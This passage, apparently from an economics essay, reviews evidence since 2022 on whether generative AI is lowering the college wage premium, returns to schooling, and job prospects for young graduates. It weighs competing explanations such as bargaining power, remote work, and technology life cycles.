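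That is a sound plan for increasing the supply of skills, provided employers keep wanting them. In *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs*, published in June 2026 by the American education news site Chalkbeat, Matt Barnum questions whether they will. He treats the race as a bargain in which each generation stayed at school longer and the economy rewarded it. AI could break the bargain by replacing large numbers of white-collar workers, and demand for higher education would then probably fall. Barnum mentions a study in which highly educated people did much better than others on a workplace problem without AI, but only slightly better with it. He says that nobody knows how AI will change the economy, and that most data do not show it has already ruined the prospects of young graduates.

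A different worry is that students may learn less. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites Goldin and Katz for the idea that societies recover from technological change through education, as the next generation learns what the new economy needs. This works only if people still learn. When earlier machines took over simpler mental work, schools moved on to harder work. But in Anthropic's data on about 575,000 student conversations, students most often handed AI the harder work of creating and analysing.

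Fan reviews experiments in which AI helped learning and others in which it harmed learning. In a trial with about a thousand high school students, access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers did no detectable harm. In another experiment, students who had used an AI assistant did better on a later test without it. Fan concludes that current data are not enough to determine whether AI erodes learning across the population.

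In the wage equation, all three possibilities could lower the college premium. AI tutors would increase the supply of graduates, and AI that replaces professionals would reduce demand for them. If graduates learned less, their productivity relative to other workers would fall, and at the usual elasticities their relative pay would fall too. Expanding college places makes sense in the first case, but it would do little to restore lost demand or repair poor learning. Governments therefore can't tell from a falling premium alone whether to follow the book's advice.

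### Bargaining power and the minimum wage

Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer think that the race model, and much of the debate about AI, starts from the wrong cause. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, March 2024), they blame slow wage growth for most workers on weaker unions, a lower real federal minimum wage and a change in the priorities of macroeconomic policy. They argue that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position by making it easier to organize, improving social insurance and keeping unemployment low.

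One of the Economic Policy Institute's arguments, that productivity growth has not historically come with higher unemployment or inequality, does not apply to the race model. The model is about which workers technology favours, and it does not imply that faster productivity growth raises inequality.

The rest of their case is closer to Katz's view than it first seems. Katz treats unions and the minimum wage as a third influence on pay, alongside supply and demand. In the IMF profile he attributed 50 to 60 percent of the rise in wage inequality since 1980 to education falling behind the demand for skill. He named unions, the minimum wage, executive pay and outsourcing among the other causes.

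His slides also cite a 2024 article by Vogel, who added the minimum wage to the model and found a smaller slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s. This is probably because a falling real minimum wage widened the premium in the 1980s, which is counted in the original equation as a surge in demand followed by a slowdown. Vogel's result supports the critics' point that wage policy matters, but it also brings the estimated growth in demand closer to the steady trend Goldin and Katz originally described.

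James K. Galbraith rejects the model altogether in INET's *Labor Day 2025* (2025). He argues that politics and the wider economy determine pay, citing the job market for economists as an example. Katz had placed only three of his seven new PhDs in tenure-track jobs that year, and another economist had suggested that AI was partly to blame. Galbraith asks why highly skilled people are struggling to find work if new technology raises demand for them.

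Economists are a poor test of that claim, because universities were also cutting jobs as public funding fell. Galbraith's point about wages is stronger. When demand drops, most employers of professionals hire fewer people instead of lowering salaries, and universities did the same with new PhDs. The race model assumes that pay adjusts until everyone has work. If AI reduces demand for new graduates, the first sign may be fewer job offers, with little change in the wage premium among those who have jobs.

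## What wages and employment show since 2022

After several flat years, the American college wage premium has fallen sharply. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, is the most direct test so far of whether demand for graduates is still growing as the race model assumes. It uses the Current Population Survey, a large monthly survey of American households, to compare graduates with everyone who lacks a bachelor's degree. The premium fell from 62.6 log points in 2022 to 57.5 in 2026, which means graduates went from earning 87 percent more than other workers to 78 percent more, about the same as in the mid-1990s. These figures don't match premiums measured against high school graduates alone.

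According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), a personal finance site's account of the paper, graduates' real hourly pay fell by about 2 percent over the four years, the first such fall in data going back to 1979. Other workers' real pay rose by about 3.3 percent, which accounts for roughly three fifths of the narrowing of the pay gap. The graduates' loss is more unusual than the other workers' gain, which was less than 1 percent a year.

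### The estimate of negative demand

The three economists extend the race model's series for relative demand, which begins in 1914, to 2026. Like Goldin and Katz, they infer demand from wages and supply. They find that relative demand for graduates fell every year from 2022 to 2026 while the number of graduates kept growing, and describe this as the first sustained fall in the series.

The premium fell by 5.1 log points in four years, or about 1.3 a year. With an elasticity of 1.62, the wage equation implies that relative demand fell if relative supply grew by less than 2.1 log points a year. The threshold is 1.3 for an elasticity of 1 and 3.2 for an elasticity of 2.5. A higher elasticity therefore implies a larger fall in demand, and a low enough one could imply no fall.

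The recent fall in relative demand for graduates may not be the first, because Goldin and Katz's own figures, taken literally, also imply one in the 1940s. Four years is a short period for a method that economists have mostly applied to decades. Relative demand can also fall because employers want more workers without degrees, even if they want as many graduates as before.

### How much of the fall goes with AI exposure

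To look for a link with AI, the three economists scored each occupation from 0 to 1 by how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure lowered wages by 8.6 log points compared with 2022. Graduates' occupations scored 0.473 on average, and other workers' scored 0.302. Multiplying the difference of 0.171 by 8.6 gives about 1.5 log points, and the paper attributes roughly 28 percent of the fall in the premium to graduates' greater exposure. The College Investor gives a range of 28 to 32 percent, and the rest of the fall remains unexplained.

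The economists call these patterns "noncausal", and this kind of comparison can't support a stronger claim. Occupations with high exposure also tend to allow remote work, and many are in industries sensitive to interest rates. If either factor held down pay after 2022, its effect would be counted as AI's. The calculation could also miss part of AI's effect, because it assumes that a graduate and a non-graduate in the same occupation lose equally. The economics blog Marginal Revolution called the result interesting but added, "I do not see AI as driving these changes."

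The same team tested some of these alternatives in a companion paper, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), which studied knowledge-intensive industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared occupations within the same industry, which removes the effect of industry-wide shocks, and controlled for how often job advertisements in each occupation mentioned remote work. From before ChatGPT's release to 2025, the median wage in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by 4.9 percent relative to the median wage in one at the 10th. They found no detectable change in employment.

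Pay for new hires fell further. In data from Revelio, a company that compiles online résumés and job advertisements, the same step in exposure was associated with 8.7 percent lower advertised wages and 10.8 percent lower starting wages by 2026. Starting wages fell by about 7.5 percent in junior positions, including for people over 40, and by 3.2 percent in mid-level positions, with no significant effect in senior positions.

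Workers in exposed occupations also moved straight to another employer less often. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, but the rate of leaving work for long periods did not change. Azar and colleagues infer that exposed workers have fewer outside offers, which gives employers more power to set pay. In the race model, that added power would appear as lower demand.

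### Returns to schooling and experience

If AI supplies some of the knowledge people gain at school, the pay gap between workers in the same occupation should also narrow. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for this narrowing in the Current Population Survey from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, including lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, including waiters and truck drivers. Their exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT's release.

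In exposed occupations, an extra year of schooling raised pay by 7.5 log points before ChatGPT's release and by 6.9 afterwards. In the least exposed occupations, it raised pay by 1.7 log points in both periods. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.55 log points per year of schooling (standard error 0.19), or a little over half a percent of pay. Over a four-year degree, the fall is about 2.2 log points.

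In exposed occupations, the value of one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, barely changed for those at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points for those at twenty-five. Beginners therefore fell further behind colleagues with a few years of practice, which fits the larger wage losses in junior jobs. According to the paper, AI makes knowledge that people can write down abundant, which raises the value of judgment learned on the job. People pick up this judgment fastest early in their careers. Late in a career, some experience consists of routines that AI makes obsolete.

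The result for schooling depends on how one treats the highest earners. To protect privacy, the survey used to record very high earnings at a fixed cap. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Census Bureau began replacing the cap with an average of top earners' pay. The limit affects 11.5 percent of observations in exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the others. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues used the new values as published, the effect shrank from −0.55 to −0.09. They consider that check too harsh because it gives every top earner in a month the same wage, whatever their schooling. With the old cap applied to all years, the effect was −0.53.

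The second check is fairer, but a result this sensitive to a change in record-keeping should be confirmed with other data. The change can't explain the fall in the overall premium, though. It raised the recorded pay of top earners, who tend to be highly educated, so by itself it would have raised the measured premium.

The timing is harder to explain with AI. The return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, more than the average for the whole period. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the effect to start small and grow as more firms adopted the technology. On the other hand, the return showed no sign of decline in the four years before the release, and a test using January 2020 as a false start date found no effect.

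Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite findings that seem to conflict with theirs. Absawy (2026) used the same survey and reported a rising education premium, possibly because of its treatment of capped earnings. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and ruled out effects on average earnings larger than 1 percent. The Danish result makes a large general loss of pay from early AI use less likely, but it is compatible with a narrower premium, because average earnings can stay the same while the return to schooling falls.

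### Jobs for young graduates

The evidence on employment is mostly about young people, and it seems contradictory at first. Azar and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a significant decline in employment only among workers aged 22 to 25. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found worse outcomes for new graduates whose majors lead to exposed jobs. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) follow firms that advertise for people to integrate generative AI into their work.

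| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records from ADP, covering millions of workers, to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs | Employment in exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed; no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Census Bureau study of new graduates | College majors, by the AI exposure of the jobs they usually lead to | For the most exposed, initial employment down 5 percentage points and earnings down 13 percent |
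| Current Population Survey, June to August 2026 | Recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers without degrees | No significant rise in relative unemployment |
| Résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, 2015–2025 | Firms that adopt generative AI with firms that do not | Junior employment falls sharply at adopters |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. When a graduate who can't find a programming job works in a shop instead, the number of young programmers falls, but the graduate is not unemployed. The Census Bureau's results fit this, since moves into lower-paying sectors account for part of the 13 percent fall in earnings. Such moves can also lower the college premium without raising graduate unemployment.

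Averaging over all graduates also hides losses in a few fields. In an earlier draft of the Census study, Cody Orr, Lee Tucker and Lawrence Warren explain that they identify the graduates most at risk by linking each major to the occupations its graduates entered soon after finishing, and then to the AI exposure of those occupations. Suppose these graduates made up a fifth of all new graduates and their unemployment rate rose by 5 percentage points. The rate for all new graduates would then rise by 1 point, which a household survey with few recent graduates could easily miss.

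Comparing graduates with young people without degrees could also miss an effect of AI. If AI reduced the jobs open to those without degrees too, for instance in customer service, unemployment would rise in both groups and the difference between them would not change. Fairlie and Wu also looked for a spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, which a slow decline since 2023 might not produce.

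These differences don't explain everything. When Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed, recent graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations where remote work was available, but no clear link between rising unemployment and AI exposure.

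The wider job market shows little sign of a collapse either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that the four occupational groups with the most job growth since 2023 employ 85 percent of young graduates. Employment in professional and related occupations grew by 3.1 percent over that period. Entry-level jobs can shrink within groups this broad, so young programmers may still have lost jobs, but a general fall in jobs for graduates is less likely.

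### A slowdown that began earlier

Some of the premium's weakness predates generative AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed, college graduates earned 39 percent more than high school graduates in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000, but the gap then changed little for about 20 years. Katz also notes a modest narrowing of overall wage inequality in the decade before 2025. Goldin and Katz's equation was already overpredicting the premium before ChatGPT existed.

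Slower growth in demand can explain a plateau, but to explain the fall since 2022, that growth must have slowed further, perhaps until it turned negative. There is some evidence that part of the recent compression continues an older trend. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared two groups of occupations with fairly low AI exposure and found that the difference in returns to schooling was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and that the trend did not break when it was released.

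### Tight labour markets and remote work

A shortage of low-paid workers could also narrow the premium, by raising the pay of people without degrees. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) summarizes a 2023 study by Autor and co-authors on the tight labour market after the pandemic. In that study, pay rose most for low-skilled workers, and within three years this reversed about a third of four decades' growth in wage inequality. The gains were largest among people who changed jobs, as one would expect when employers compete for staff.

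This explanation fits the years around 2022 better than the years since. It could account for some of the 3.3 percent rise in other workers' pay. It doesn't explain why graduates' real pay fell, or why wages slowed most in exposed occupations within the same industry.

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI because many of the same jobs are suited to both. Remote work could lower graduates' pay both because they trade pay for the chance to work at home and because employers can hire from a wider area. In the companion paper by Azar and colleagues, the wage losses remained after controlling for remote work, which is fairly good evidence that remote work doesn't explain all of them. However, their control measures how often job advertisements offer remote work, not how much pay workers would give up for it. Remote work may affect employment more than pay, since Fairlie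 and Wu found a link between remote work and unemployment in 2026.

Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks that new research on college majors strengthens the case for AI's role, but that this hiring correction is still part of the explanation. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) writes for the Dallas Fed that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently. The hiring correction can't explain most of the fall in returns to schooling, because the estimated fall was still 0.49 log points when Levy Yeyati and colleagues left out computer and mathematical occupations.

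### When new technologies grow old

A slower process may explain the long plateau. In *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) used text data to find that technologies rely heavily on skilled workers at first and less as they age. New technologies need people who can work out how to use them. As methods settle, people with less education can do more of the work.

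Demand for graduates therefore depends on how many technologies are new at a given time. Suppose graduates hold 60 percent of the jobs that involve new technologies and 40 percent of those that involve old ones. If each kind made up half of all jobs, graduates would hold 50 percent of the total. If invention slowed and jobs involving new technologies fell to a quarter of the total, graduates would hold 45 percent, even though no machine had replaced any of them.

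Hassan and colleagues find that the creation of new technologies sped up from the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. When they put this pattern into their model, the college premium rises by 32 percent, then begins to fall in the 2010s. The model also explains why the premium rose first for young workers and mainly in cities. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) presents these results and research by Autor and three co-authors on pay in newly created occupations as two examples of a life cycle in the demand for skill.

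This explains why demand might speed up and slow down, changes that the race model includes only as breaks in its trend. It also means a fall in demand need not be permanent. In the example, if a new wave of inventions raised the new technologies' share of jobs to three quarters, graduates would hold 55 percent of all jobs. Generative AI could start such a wave if firms had to develop many new products and ways of working based on it.

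Ageing is gradual, however, so it explains a plateau and a slow decline much better than a loss of 5 log points in four years. Generative AI may also depart from the usual cycle. If it helps people without degrees use new technologies from the start, a new wave would raise demand for graduates less than earlier waves did.
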